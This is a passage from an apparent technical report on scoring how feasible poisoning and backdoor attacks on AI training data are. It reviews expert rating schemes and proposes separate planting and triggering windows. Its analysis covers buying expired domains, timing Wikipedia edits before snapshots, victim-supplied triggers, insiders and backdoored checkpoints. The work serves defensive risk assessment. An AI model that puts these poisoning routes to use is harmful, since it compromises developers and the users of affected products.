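That access is greatest in languages with little other text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media, including independent public broadcasters, supplied 0.19% of pages in the English FineWeb dataset in 2025. In the multilingual version, the share was 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. Among the English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers, which increased the controlled outlets' share without any effort by them.

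Volunteers can also have some influence. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how Wikipedia edits by a group of animal-welfare advocates affected language models. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, so they weren't poisoning either, but someone with worse intentions would start with the same access.

### What a thin record can mean

The lack of a confirmed pretraining backdoor could mean that few people have tried, that attempts failed, or that some succeeded and nobody noticed.

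Probably few people have tried to poison pretraining data. An attacker can get a chatbot to repeat a claim within a day by publishing a page for it to find, or get into a company's computers by hijacking a software package. Poisoning pretraining data is slow, and the attacker can't be sure it will work. The idea is also new. The 250-document result appeared in October 2025, and anything people planted in response may only now be reaching released models. The lack of recorded attempts as of December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that nobody tried during the past year.

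Failed attempts would mostly leave no trace. Filters discard poisoned pages along with billions of others, and nobody records which ones contained an attack. Poison that gets through may still be too sparse to affect the model, or its effect may fade in post-training. If failures are common, the feasibility rating should be lower, but outsiders cannot count them.

Undetected successful attacks are the hardest to rule out, because only the attacker knows the trigger, and they have good reason to keep it secret. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor rely heavily on news reports, so they won't include a behaviour that no user has seen. Most detection methods also need the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models.

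The lack of publicly known successful backdoors is weak evidence that none have occurred. If each successful backdoor had a 10% chance of becoming public within the period in question, and there had been 20 of them, the chance that none had become public would still be about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). The 10% figure is an assumption, but nobody has the data to replace it with a better one.

A lack of reported cases is more informative about attempts to change a model's ordinary answers. A propaganda campaign works only if it affects the answers users see, so researchers can look for the effect by asking the same questions in different languages or with web search switched off. They could still miss small shifts, and any they found could have another cause.

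Developers could settle some of this, but few describe their training data in enough detail for outsiders to search it for poison, and no major developer appears to publish a record of the poisoning attempts it has found. *TildeOpen LLM* is a partial exception. It explains how its developers removed Russian state propaganda and says that, to their knowledge, nobody had used such an approach in training a language model before.

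California's frontier AI law doesn't fill the gap either. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines those incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A developer who found a backdoor before it had done any harm probably wouldn't have to report it. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests.

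## How experts have rated these attacks so far

Too few attacks on training data have been recorded to estimate feasibility from success rates, so analysts have relied mostly on expert judgement. The resulting ratings show which parts of an attack specialists consider hard, but they depend heavily on what the raters assume about access to the training data.

### A French score for technical ease

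*Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026) has the most directly usable ratings. In it, a working group from two French organisations, Campus Cyber (cybersecurity) and Hub France IA (AI), scored attacks on five criteria, each from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy). This is the reverse of attack potential, where higher numbers mean harder attacks.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Long preparation, and several weeks to several months to carry out | Some preparation, and several days to a week | No preparation, and a few hours to a day |
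| Resources | Considerable money, people and equipment, as a state might have | Some of each, as an organised group might have | Nothing in particular, so within reach of amateurs |
| Expertise | Very advanced or specific skills, or purpose-built tools | Simple techniques or public tools | No specific skills or tools |
| Knowledge | Complete knowledge of how the model fits into its surroundings | Some knowledge of the system or the model | No specific knowledge |
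| Access | An internal account with elevated rights | An ordinary internal account | No special rights |

The group averages the five scores and rounds the result to 1 (low ease), 2 (medium) or 3 (high):

*technical ease = (time + resources + expertise + knowledge + access) / 5*

The table below shows both poisoning ratings and three others for comparison.

| Attack | Time | Resources | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Average | Rating |
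|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium |
| Backdoor poisoning | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Medium |
| Users corrupting the chatbot Tay | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | High |
| Tampering with a chatbot's retrieval database | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | High |
| Misleading inputs to a finished model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | Medium |

According to these scores, an amateur with no special rights could attempt either kind of poisoning in about a week, using public tools and some knowledge of the target.

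#### What averaging and rounding do

Rounding discards most of the information in the scores. Of the 243 possible combinations of scores on the five criteria, 201 (83%) round to medium, so poisoning, at 2.4, gets the same rating as misleading inputs, at 1.8. An analyst could move poisoning to high by raising its score for time, expertise or knowledge by one level, but would have to lower its scores by five levels in total to move it to low.

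Averaging the scores lets easy criteria offset a hard one that could block the attack. Tampering with a retrieval database requires elevated internal rights, the hardest level of access, yet its average score is easier than that for poisoning data anyone can reach. An attacker who can't get those rights can't carry out the attack, however easy it is on the other four criteria.

The scores for Tay show how much the ratings depend on individual judgements. Elsewhere in the same document, the group gives an example of a very similar attack on a public chatbot 3 on every criterion. It gives Tay only 2 for resources and 2 for access. An access score of 2 means the attacker needs an internal account, although Tay's attackers needed only free Twitter accounts. Both sets of scores round to high. If the group had marked Tay down by one more level, a chatbot that users corrupted within a day would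 have had the same rating as poisoning a training dataset.

#### Access without a window of opportunity

The access criterion covers the kind of account an attacker needs, but no criterion covers how long the access lasts or when the attacker has to use it. Someone who can edit Wikipedia at any time scores 3, and so does someone whose edit has to land within an hour of a snapshot. A single access score also doesn't distinguish access to the training data from the later access to the product's inputs that many backdoors require.

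The French scale omits the window of opportunity, a factor that could decide the rating on the automotive scale. The levels of the two scales don't match exactly, but the poisoning scores convert to roughly 1 point for elapsed time, 3 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and none for equipment, or 7 in total. An unlimited window adds no points, so feasibility is high. A difficult window adds 10, which raises the total to 17 and lowers feasibility to medium.

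Campus Cyber and Hub France IA call their estimates "purely subjective" and ask readers to adapt them to their own organisation. They consider the time criterion especially unreliable, because an attack that took a day to prepare three years ago may now take less. Their method has no step to check whether different raters agree. The backdoor sheet covers only predictive models and mostly cites work on image classifiers and object detectors. The group had not yet written its sheets on corrupted model parameters, malicious code and substituted models, so it has no ratings for most of the supply-chain attacks described earlier.

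### Eight experts compare attacks in pairs

An older study, *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021), did measure agreement. The researchers listed the access and knowledge that each attack requires and had eight specialists compare these requirements two at a time. The specialists typically judged which of two capabilities is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much, on a nine-point scale. Experts whose answers contradicted one another had to revise them. The researchers then converted the answers into weights for calculating a severity score for each attack.

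Agreement among the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.6 counts as strong. Poisoning attacks scored between 5.6 and 6.8. Misleading a finished model with altered inputs scored between 6.9 and 7.9, and copying a model by querying it scored 8.0. These scores reflect each attack's impact as well as its feasibility, but the attacker's requirements carried the most weight.

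Bitton and colleagues say poisoning scores low because the attacker needs write access to the training set. The lowest-scoring versions also require complete knowledge of the developer's system. The others require only general knowledge of the task and data, plus a similar dataset for training a substitute model.

The researchers illustrate the consequences with an imaginary company that retrains its model every hour on data from an internal database. To poison the model, an attacker has to break into the company's web server, exploit a flaw in the database and then make the poisoning work. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps by the impact gives the risk:

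*0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10*

An attacker who misleads the finished model needs only one step, which has a probability of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is about 0.20. On these figures, the company should deal with misleading inputs first.

The order can reverse if the training data come from the public web, because the attacker no longer has to break in. Without the first two steps, the risk from poisoning is 0.35 × 0.66, or 0.23. This figure assumes that the planted material is certain to enter the training set, but poisoning would remain the larger risk if the chance of that were above about 86%. The study's ranking therefore applies better to a company that collects its own data than to one that trains on web pages.

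The probabilities are fixed numbers that the researchers assigned to labels, not measurements. "Low" attack performance became 0.35 and "medium" became 0.6. The experts' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they answered two years before Carlini and colleagues published prices for control of public datasets. If the experts all believed that training data are hard to reach, they would have agreed just as strongly whether or not that was true.

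### Measuring the effort of one attack

In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) carried out a backdoor attack and recorded what it required, rather than asking experts. They used a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card to train a small classifier on images of German road signs, half of which they had poisoned. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 6%.

They recorded the effort in three forms:

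- 21 steps, where a step is a sub-goal such as choosing a trigger or training a substitute classifier
- 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes, including training
- 9% of the processor's capacity and about 8,100 megabytes of graphics memory

Schröder and Breier concluded that they couldn't combine steps, seconds and megabytes into a single value for the attacker's effort. These measures have no common unit, and there were no comparable measurements of other attacks to show whether 21 steps is a lot. They expect comparisons to become possible once people have measured more attacks the same way.

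The attack-potential method gets around this problem by assigning points to every level of every factor. Someone still has to decide how many weeks of work equal an expert's skill, and a different choice could change the rating. This is a good reason to publish each factor's score alongside the total, so that readers can see what produced it. The total is still useful because a company has to decide which attacks to deal with first, and separate scores don't rank them.

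The experiment also leaves out gaining access to the training data, which is probably the hardest part of poisoning for an outsider. Its attacker already controls half of the training images, which nobody could achieve in a web-scale dataset. The 17 minutes cover only computing, not the time needed to find a dataset, place the material and wait for a developer to use it. The classifier had no defences, because the researchers wanted to find the greatest damage and the least effort. The result is therefore a useful lower limit on the technical work.

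### Multiplying the conditions

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, combine judgement with success rates from published experiments. The owner of a system fills in a questionnaire about the system and one particular kind of attacker. One question asks how easily that attacker could compromise the data used for training or retraining. The framework converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the numbers for all the conditions an attack requires:

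*feasibility = score for condition 1 × score for condition 2 × …*

It then rescales the result and multiplies it by the attack's success rate and impact to produce a risk score of up to 10.

Multiplying scores gives a serious obstacle much more weight than averaging them does. If an attack has four conditions that score 1 and a fifth that scores 0.1, the average is 0.82 but the product is 0.1. With multiplication, a condition that scores 0 rules the attack out, as it should. But attacks with more conditions tend to score lower, so the result depends on how finely someone has divided the conditions. Splitting one condition that scores 0.5 into two that each score 0.5 would halve the product without making the attack any harder.

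The success rates come from academic papers published since 2010. A language model extracted the figures, with an average accuracy of 0.8 on the 50 records that researchers checked by hand. If no published attack closely matches the system, the framework uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. These figures are measurements, but most poisoning experiments start with the training data already poisoned, so the owner's answer to the questionnaire has to account for nearly all the difficulty of getting the poison into the data.

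The researchers tested the framework on six real systems. One was a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop, and the assumed attacker could pose as a buyer and submit reviews. The highest risk score, 5.984, went to submitting many versions of a review to see which rank well. No poisoning attack was among the top five, so none scored above 2.682, the fifth-highest score.

This ranking is plausible, since an attacker who experiments with reviews sees the result quickly, without waiting for the shop to retrain its model. But submitted reviews may also end up in the training data, depending on how the shop selects them. The researchers withheld the owners' answers for confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how easy the shop thought this route was.

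Three specialists gave the framework an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy across the six systems. They saw its rankings before judging them and answered as a group, which probably made agreement more likely. Nobody compared the rankings with actual attacks. Shabtai also worked on the 2021 study, so the two projects aren't fully independent evidence that poisoning is a lesser risk than misleading a finished model.

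### Disagreement about the window of opportunity

Even analysts who use the same scale can disagree. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues, writing from within the car industry, reported that the attack-potential method produces inconsistent ratings that often don't reflect reality. Greiner's team singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently, and proposed modified scales.

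This disagreement can easily change a rating. In the hardware attacks that Breier and Hou rate, needing access to a stranger's car adds 10 points, while the medium-feasibility band is only 6 points wide and the low-feasibility band only 5. Two analysts who agree on everything else could therefore score the same attack at 13 points (high feasibility) and 23 points (low feasibility).

Analysts could disagree even more about poisoning. One might rate the window of opportunity as unlimited because anyone can publish a web page at any time. Another might rate it as difficult because the attacker has to wait months for a crawl and never touches the model during training.

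The standard's simplest method avoids this argument by using only the attack vector. It rates feasibility as high for every attack over a network and very low for every attack that needs physical access. Poisoning through the web would always be rated high, regardless of what the developer's filters remove or how many documents the attack needs. Analysts would agree more often, but only because they would be ignoring most of the evidence.

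Kamtam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *WOLVES*, tried to estimate the window by simulation. They modelled a Bluetooth attack on connected vehicles, with one attacker and one target, in two scenarios on different UK motorways. They combined prior information with the simulation data to estimate the probability that the attack would succeed. They chose this approach because expert opinion is subjective and the historical incident data needed to check it aren't readily available. According to Breier and Hou, Kamtam and colleagues also found that the standard factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones.

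The motorway results don't apply to training data, but the same approach could. The estimate that a snapshot would capture 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia comes from a similar calculation, based on edit histories instead of traffic. An analyst could use such a figure to justify a score for the window of opportunity, and another analyst could check it.

### How far the ratings rest on measured attacks

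None of these ratings is based on a measured attack that runs from planting the material to changing a released product. Readers can still compare the French scores for poisoning with the measurements in earlier sections, one criterion at a time.

The scores of 3 for resources and access are well supported for public web data. An attacker using only public information could have bought control of 0.01% of some image datasets for $60 a year. The scores don't apply to a private post-training dataset, which an outsider may have no way to reach.

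The other three scores depend on the attack. Knowledge should be 3 instead of 2 for a fully open model, because the developer has published the data and often the filters. Expertise could also be 3 for someone who plants a simple claim about a product, but 1 for someone who has to develop a reliable backdoor for an agent. The score of 2 for time is reasonable if it covers only the attacker's own work, but it should be 1 if it also includes the months before a developer trains on the material.

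The average for poisoning web data ranges from 2.0 to 2.8 depending on these choices, so the rating could be either medium or high. The published 2.4 is a reasonable middle value, but an analyst who uses it should specify the planted behaviour, the dataset and the point at which they stop counting time.

The five criteria also leave out the chance that an attempt works. Two attackers who each plant 250 documents could get the same score for technical ease, even if one wants a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish and the other wants one that makes an agent run commands. In the experiments, 250 documents were enough for the first backdoor but not the second.

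None of these four studies appears to rate malicious model files or hijacked software packages, the attacks with the best record of real use. Criminals have repeatedly used both, so an analyst has real incidents to work from but no published expert score to compare with.

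## Window of opportunity and access before deployment

An attacker who poisons training data may need access both to a source of the data and, later, to the finished product. Two analysts who agree on every fact will score the window of opportunity differently if one looks only at a public data source and rates it unlimited, while the other looks only at a closed product and rates it difficult. The most defensible approach is to score both kinds of access and use the more difficult rating. The existing definitions need some rewording for this, because they describe a product that the attacker can hold or log in to.

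### What the existing wording assumes

The window of opportunity factor comes from ISO/IEC 18045. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024) confirms that Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) has the same technical wording. Every level of the factor refers to the "TOE" (target of evaluation), the product under test. Access counts as unlimited only if the attacker runs no risk of detection "during access to the TOE" and has no trouble getting enough "TOE samples".

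Of the guidance's terms, "samples" fits a training run worst. The guidance counts samples because an attacker may destroy hardware while experimenting, and getting more takes effort if the developer controls distribution. A model in training has no spare copies. An analyst could count planted pages instead, and any attack with 250 documents would then be rated "difficult", since that level starts at a hundred samples. But web pages aren't scarce in the way that controlled hardware is, and the work of filling in thousands of comment boxes already counts towards elapsed time.

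"Detection" also means something different for an attacker who plants text than for one who probes a product. The product's owner may notice the probing, whereas a moderator may delete the planted text long after the attacker has logged off.

Other parts of the wording better accommodate attacks made before deployment. Common Criteria evaluators are supposed to recognise that some attacks take a lot of work offline and then only brief access to the product, which is a fair description of a backdoor. The lowest level, "unnecessary / unlimited access", covers attacks that need no opportunity. The automotive scale shortens this name to "unlimited", so an analyst could easily overlook attacks that require no access to the product.

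The automotive standard's own definitions are less of an obstacle than its scale. ISO/SAE define an attack path as a set of deliberate actions that bring about a threat, and an action can come years before the product does. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives the standard's knowledge factor as knowledge of the "item or component", and a component only has to be a logically and technically separable part. A model can meet that definition. The standard even has a term, "out-of-context", for components that a supplier develops without a specific item in mind, and a pretrained model that a carmaker downloads fits it closely. (A model that runs on a back-end server is outside the standard's scope, though a team may still consider it.)

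So a team can list poisoning as an attack path under ISO/SAE 21434. What it lacks is a way to score the window.

### The four windows

Between the attacker's first action and the harm, a poisoning attack has to pass through four windows, each under someone else's control.

| Window | Who controls it | How long it lasts | Whether it recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the material | Site owners, moderators, domain registrars or hosting platforms | From minutes for a reverted edit to a year or more for a leased domain | Yes, until someone blocks the attacker |
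| Capture by a crawl, snapshot or download | Whoever runs the crawler, publishes the snapshot or downloads the dataset | Usually moments for any one page | Yes, monthly for Wikipedia's public snapshots and irregularly for most other pages |
| Use in a training run | The developer | Until the developer fixes the data for that stage of training | Once per stage for a given model, and again for later models |
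| Triggering in the deployed product | The company running the product, and its users | As long as the model, or one built on it, stays in use | Yes, whenever the product reads new input |

The material has to be in place at the moment of capture, so the first two windows must overlap. This makes a Wikipedia edit hard to time, but it isn't a problem for someone who buys an expired domain.

Missing a snapshot usually only delays the attacker. If a well-timed edit has a 6.5% chance of being captured, as Carlini and colleagues estimated, an attacker who tries once a month has about a 55% chance of at least one capture within a year. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the 2022 estimate still holds for Wikimedia's new export. The backdoors that researchers have tested need far more than one captured page, but the same calculation applies to each page the attacker edits.

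Poisoned text stays in a crawl after the window for placing it has closed, because correcting the live page doesn't change the stored copy. Developers also reuse old crawls, so text captured years ago can still reach a new model unless deduplication replaces it with a later, clean copy.

An outside attacker does nothing during the training window. The developer decides which sources to use, how to filter them and when to stop collecting, and the attacker may not know that any of this is happening. An analyst should separately report the inclusion probability, the chance that the poisoned data enters the training set, because asking how much access the attacker needs is not useful here.

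### Waiting doesn't count as effort

Poisoning can involve a year of waiting, and analysts have to decide whether to count that as elapsed time. The Common Criteria definition includes the time needed to "sustain effort required to mount the attack". Someone who posts comments in January and then waits for a model to come out in December sustains no effort for most of the year, so on this reading only the attacker's working time counts.

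Counting the wait can also distort the total. On the automotive scale, a six-month wait scores 17 points as elapsed time. If the analyst also rates the window of opportunity as difficult because of the wait, that adds 10 points, which is enough to rate the attack as very low feasibility before considering skill or equipment.

The effects of a long wait are better counted elsewhere, though there is a reasonable case for counting them here. The wait puts off attackers who want quick results, but that affects how many people will try, which is a question of probability. It also prevents attackers from correcting mistakes, which matters mainly because it raises the skill needed to get the attack right first time. An analyst can reflect that in the expertise score.

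HEAVENS, an automotive threat-analysis method that many companies already use, treats elapsed time as secondary and scores only the other four factors. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting compared it with the attack-potential method over all 256 combinations of those factors. The ratings agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level.

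This comparison provides weaker support than it appears to, because Röttgermann and colleagues calculated elapsed time as half the sum of the other four scores. An attack that was easy in every other way was therefore automatically scored as quick. Poisoning may be easy but slow, and their test could not include such an attack.

### Scoring access to the data source

The simplest option is to replace "access to the product" with "access to the data source" and keep the rest of the scale unchanged. The score then reflects access at the point where the attacker acts. Analysts can also use real measurements, such as the price of expired domains or the share of comment pages that accept posts without an account. The rating would correctly improve if a developer switched from the open web to a licensed collection.

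Almost anyone can write something on the web, so rating the window of opportunity by source access would make nearly every web-based attack unlimited. A backdoor in a public chatbot would get the same score as one in an agent that reads only a company's internal files, although the trigger may never reach that agent. Source access is a good measure for planted preferences and other behaviours that need no trigger, but it doesn't cover whether an attacker can get a backdoor's trigger to the deployed model.

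### Scoring access to the deployed product

An analyst could instead keep the existing definitions and ask how much access the attacker needs once the product is in service. This puts poisoning on the same scale as every other threat. The company doing the assessment also often knows far more about who can reach its product than about where its model's training data came from.

This option leaves out planting. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, so the window for a backdoored chatbot would be unlimited even if the attacker had to break into a locked data store to install the backdoor. Worse, defending the training data wouldn't change the score, even if the developer started checking hashes, removed user comments and dropped every unvetted source.

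### Scoring planting and triggering separately

Scoring each half separately avoids both problems, and security evaluators already do something similar for smart cards. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, requires them to score an attack in two phases. They first score *identification*, the effort of creating an attack and demonstrating that it works. Then they score *exploitation*, the effort of repeating it on another card, and add the two scores. The general method does not divide an attack into phases, and neither does the automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434, as Breier and Hou point out.

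Identification and exploitation are rated separately because an attack can become much easier once somebody publishes instructions. ENISA therefore assumes that a different attacker carries out the exploitation, following a step-by-step script from the first. Many factors score differently in the two phases. For instance, less than a day's work scores 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation, while an expert's skill scores 5 in identification and 4 in exploitation.

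It is tempting to map identification onto planting and exploitation onto triggering. The match is poor in several ways:

- A smart card's weakness is there before anyone looks for it. A poisoner creates the weakness, and has to do so again for a model trained on other data, even with a perfect script. Research on poisoning recipes is the real equivalent of identification, and planting is already part of exploitation.
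- Identification ends with a working demonstration. Someone who plants text on the web can test the recipe on a model of their own, but can't confirm that it worked on the target until the target is available.
- ENISA award no exploitation points at all if identification reveals a master key that every card shares. A backdoor is also common to every copy of a model, so the same rule would set the triggering score to zero. Knowing the trigger doesn't get it into a company's internal system, however.
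- The smart-card method has no window of opportunity to borrow. It assumes that attackers can buy cards and study them for as long as they like, so it counts samples instead.

ENISA treat an attack as impractical if it needs too many samples relative to the number of products made, *n*. For identification, the limit is 2,000 or *n / (1 + (log n)²)*, whichever is lower. For 20,000 cards, the limit is 1,025. For a single training run, *n* is 1 and the limit is one sample, so any attack that needed a sample would, oddly, count as impractical.

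Adding two full scores would also be a mistake. The smart-card scheme raises its thresholds to allow for the addition, so a card needs 31 points to count as resistant to the strongest attackers, compared with 25 in the general method. Adding two sets of automotive scores and looking up the total in Annex G would count the same expertise twice and rate almost every attack as having very low feasibility.

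Two phases of a poisoning attack can also differ in difficulty, and the difference is worth recording. Only the window of opportunity needs a separate score for each phase. The attacker's skill, knowledge, equipment and working time can each have one score for the whole path.

#### A reworded scale

The planting score replaces "access" with its closest equivalent, exposure, which is how long the material must remain where someone could find and remove it. The levels below keep the original limits of a day and a month but are otherwise new, and no standards body has adopted them.

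| Level | Planting | Triggering |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Nobody is likely to remove the material before capture, and any later capture will do | The behaviour needs no trigger, the victim supplies it, or anyone can enter it |
| Easy | The material has to survive for less than a day, and the attacker can try again | The trigger has to stay in something the product reads for less than a day |
| Moderate | The material has to survive for less than a month, and the attacker can try again | The trigger has to stay there for less than a month |
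| Difficult | The material has to survive for a month or more, only one capture will do, or the attacker must first get into a closed source | The trigger has to stay there for a month or more, or the attacker must first get into a closed system |
| None | The developer has already fixed the data or doesn't use that source | The trigger can't reach the product |

On this scale, an attacker who buys a domain has an "unlimited" window for planting data. A Wikipedia edit timed to survive for an hour or two rates as "easy" if any snapshot will do. Comments on a well-moderated forum could rate as "moderate" or "difficult", depending on how often crawlers visit.

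A rating of "none" rules out the attack path, so it needs the most evidence. Common Criteria evaluators can use it where they know the surroundings, such as a building with regular patrols, but not for a product that attackers can reach over a network. By the same logic, a company should claim "none" for planting only if it has a reliable record of what went into the model, which few companies that download a checkpoint have.

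Annex G allows only one window score, and the higher of the two should count toward the total. This follows Breier and Hou, who give each factor the level that the complete path requires. If an analyst added the scores instead, two difficult windows would contribute 20 points, enough for a low rating on their own.

Using the higher score makes an attack that is difficult at both ends look no harder than one that is difficult at only one end, so an analyst should publish both levels. The method also takes more work than the other two and gives analysts two judgements to disagree about, but the disagreement would be visible, and they could often settle it with a measurement.

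### When the victim supplies the trigger

The choice of trigger can move the triggering score across the whole scale. Suppose the product is an agent inside a company's network that reads nothing from outside. If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to get it into the company's files, which makes triggering difficult. If the trigger is a kind of file path that employees already use, the attacker doesn't have to do anything, and the window is unlimited.

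In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the naturally occurring trigger also worked far more often than the rare string, so the attacker doesn't necessarily give up reliability for convenience.

An attacker who uses a trigger that occurs in normal work gives up control over when and where it fires. It may fire during the developer's own testing or on the machines of people the attacker isn't targeting, and each time someone may notice. The attacker also has to know what the victim's inputs look like. That knowledge is public for a common software layout, but it could be restricted or confidential for a company's private naming scheme. An analyst who gives the window of opportunity zero points should check that the knowledge score accounts for this difficulty.

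### Any model or one particular model

An attacker willing to target any popular model can wait for the next crawl, snapshot or developer. If ten developers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of training on the planted material, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does. In practice developers share sources such as Common Crawl, so the chance could be closer to 10%, but a success might then reach most of them at once.

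An attacker who wants to poison one particular model has few second chances. The developer may use only one snapshot, and outsiders seldom know which, so planting poisoned content is difficult at best, even on a site that anyone can edit. Once the developer has fixed the pretraining data, the attacker can no longer poison that model through pretraining. Later training stages may offer another opportunity, but they use smaller datasets that are harder for outsiders to reach.

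Practising the attack is also harder if the model is closed. The smart-card rules describe a "sibling product", a product already on sale that shares features with the target but has fewer protections. For a closed language model, an open model of similar design might serve as the sibling. ENISA rates a sibling "restricted" instead of "public" if it isn't publicly known that it can stand in for the target, to reflect the work of finding that out. An analyst could rate a stand-in model the same way.

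An attacker can sometimes target a particular company without targeting a particular model, by scattering poison widely and choosing a trigger that occurs only in that company's work. Planting the poison remains untargeted and takes little effort. The attack works only if the company happens to use an affected model, but large companies often use several models.

A risk assessment concerns one product, but an untargeted attacker can harm that product without knowing it exists, so the team should rate targeted and untargeted attackers as separate paths. For the untargeted attacker, the team should use the wider window, then record how likely the attacker's material is to have reached the model the team actually uses. It should also check that this attacker could cause the damage in question. For example, a backdoor that runs commands on any machine could harm any product, but one that disables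 a particular car's brakes almost certainly comes from an attacker targeting that car.

### Insiders and suppliers

Employees of the developer can change training data directly, and they may know when a run will start. An employee who makes the change shortly before the run leaves it open to discovery for less than a day, so planting poisoned data is rated "easy". It is not rated "unlimited" because that level requires a negligible risk of detection, and companies can log who edits a dataset.

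The easy window applies only to someone who already has the job. If the assumed attacker is an outsider who steals an employee's login, the analyst must also score the theft as a step on the attack path. The smart-card method similarly scores access to special test versions of a card, which attackers may obtain through collusion or theft. Evaluators add 0, 2, 5 or 9 points depending on how closely the developer guards these versions. A company could grade access to its datasets and intermediate checkpoints in the same way, but Annex G's knowledge factor already covers part of that difficulty, and the analyst shouldn't count that part twice.

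Insiders at the developer may have no advantage in triggering a backdoor, because an engineer who helped train a model may have no more access than any other outsider to the hospital or bank that later uses it.

When an attacker publishes a backdoored checkpoint, the early windows merge, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the victim will download the model. Neither window score covers this, because uploads to a public repository are unlimited even if few people want the file. An analyst should record the chance of adoption separately, as with the inclusion probability in web poisoning.

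The table shows how the window changes under each way of rating. Except in the first row, the product is a closed internal agent.

| Attack | Data source only | Deployed product only | Planting and triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased domain, rare trigger, public chatbot | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited, unlimited |
| Purchased domain, rare trigger | Unlimited | Difficult | Unlimited, difficult |
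| Purchased domain, trigger the victim supplies | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited, unlimited |
| As above, but the attacker wants one particular model | Unlimited | Unlimited | Difficult, unlimited |
| Developer's employee, rare trigger | Easy | Difficult | Easy, difficult |
| Published checkpoint, trigger the victim supplies | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited, unlimited |

Only the separate scores distinguish an attacker who would accept any model from one who wants a particular model. If the higher score counts, the window of opportunity for attacking a particular model is rated "difficult", whereas both simpler methods would give it zero points.

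### What standards offer for attacks during development

Breier and Hou give one of the most detailed treatments of the automotive scale, but their method leaves out supply-chain tampering, including hardware Trojans and counterfeit parts. They exclude it because it changes who the company has to trust, the attacker's opportunities and the sources of evidence. They keep these threats in the wider risk assessment wherever they are credible. They conclude that supply-chain manipulation needs its "own feasibility interpretation" but don't supply one.

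Two of their rules would still help with poisoning. One is a test for whether a path is worth rating. A path *dominates* another if it can cause at least the same damage and is no more demanding on any of the five factors. The dominated path then can't raise the threat's rating. If an employee could replace the finished model file as easily as poison the data, with the same consequences, the poisoning path doesn't need a rating until the company secures the file. The consequences may differ, though, because a swapped file may be easier to discover and undo.

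The other rule is to give no credit for resistance without evidence. For serious hardware attacks, the analyst assumes weak protection until somebody provides test results, even if the supplier has described its countermeasures. Likewise, a supplier's statement that it filters its training data should earn no credit. A measured survival rate for planted text in its own pipeline would count as evidence.

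Under ISO/SAE 21434, customers and suppliers are supposed to agree on who is responsible for which security activities. A company could use such an agreement to demand records of a model's training data. That helps manage the risk, but it doesn't establish how an analyst should score the window of opportunity.

Guidance written for AI has a similar gap. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation from the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz lists data poisoning and supply-chain attacks among the main threats to AI in cars. Ruiz's suggested defences include validating data, verifying suppliers and keeping an inventory of an AI system's parts. Ruiz also points to standards on the AI life cycle (ISO/IEC 5338), AI safety in road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800) and AI cybersecurity (ISO/IEC 27090).

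Wallace Ruiz proposes certifying AI components under SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices, partly because full Common Criteria certification may be too difficult for systems that keep changing. The proposed scope lists the model's parameters, interfaces and retraining mechanisms, but not the original training data. The only requirement worked out in detail limits how far altered inputs may mislead a finished model.

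The missing pieces Wallace Ruiz names include a catalogue of attack methods for AI and requirements that cover the life cycle and retraining. Smart-card evaluators have had such a catalogue for years. Their industry also revises the point values from time to time, and a certification body settles the score when a developer and a testing laboratory disagree. Companies that rate poisoning today have no comparable body, so they will have to write their own definitions of the window and apply them consistently.

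## A worked rating of four attack paths

A rating is easier to check if the analyst gives a reason for each factor. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) does this well for an attack that feeds a car false readings of its position in the lane. The attack scores 8 points, or high feasibility. The attacker needs up to a week (1 point) and proficient skill (3), because the method fits a standard statistical model to recorded data. Public knowledge (0) and a laptop (0) are enough. The window of opportunity is moderate (4), because the attacker must record normal traffic and be able to alter one of the car's signals. A version that requires the manufacturer's confidential design data scores 21, or low feasibility, though it pushes the simulated car just as far out of its lane.

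The ratings below use the same format and Annex G's example values. They are illustrations, since nobody appears to have published ratings of these paths on this scale. Elapsed time covers only the attacker's own work, and the window is the harder of the planting and triggering windows, following the recommendation in the previous section. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker will accept any model that picks up the material.

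### An expired domain, factor by factor

Suppose a company trains an image model on a dataset published as a list of web addresses, then uses the model to scan public forums for banned pictures every few hours. An attacker wants the model to mislabel one chosen picture so that it passes the scan.

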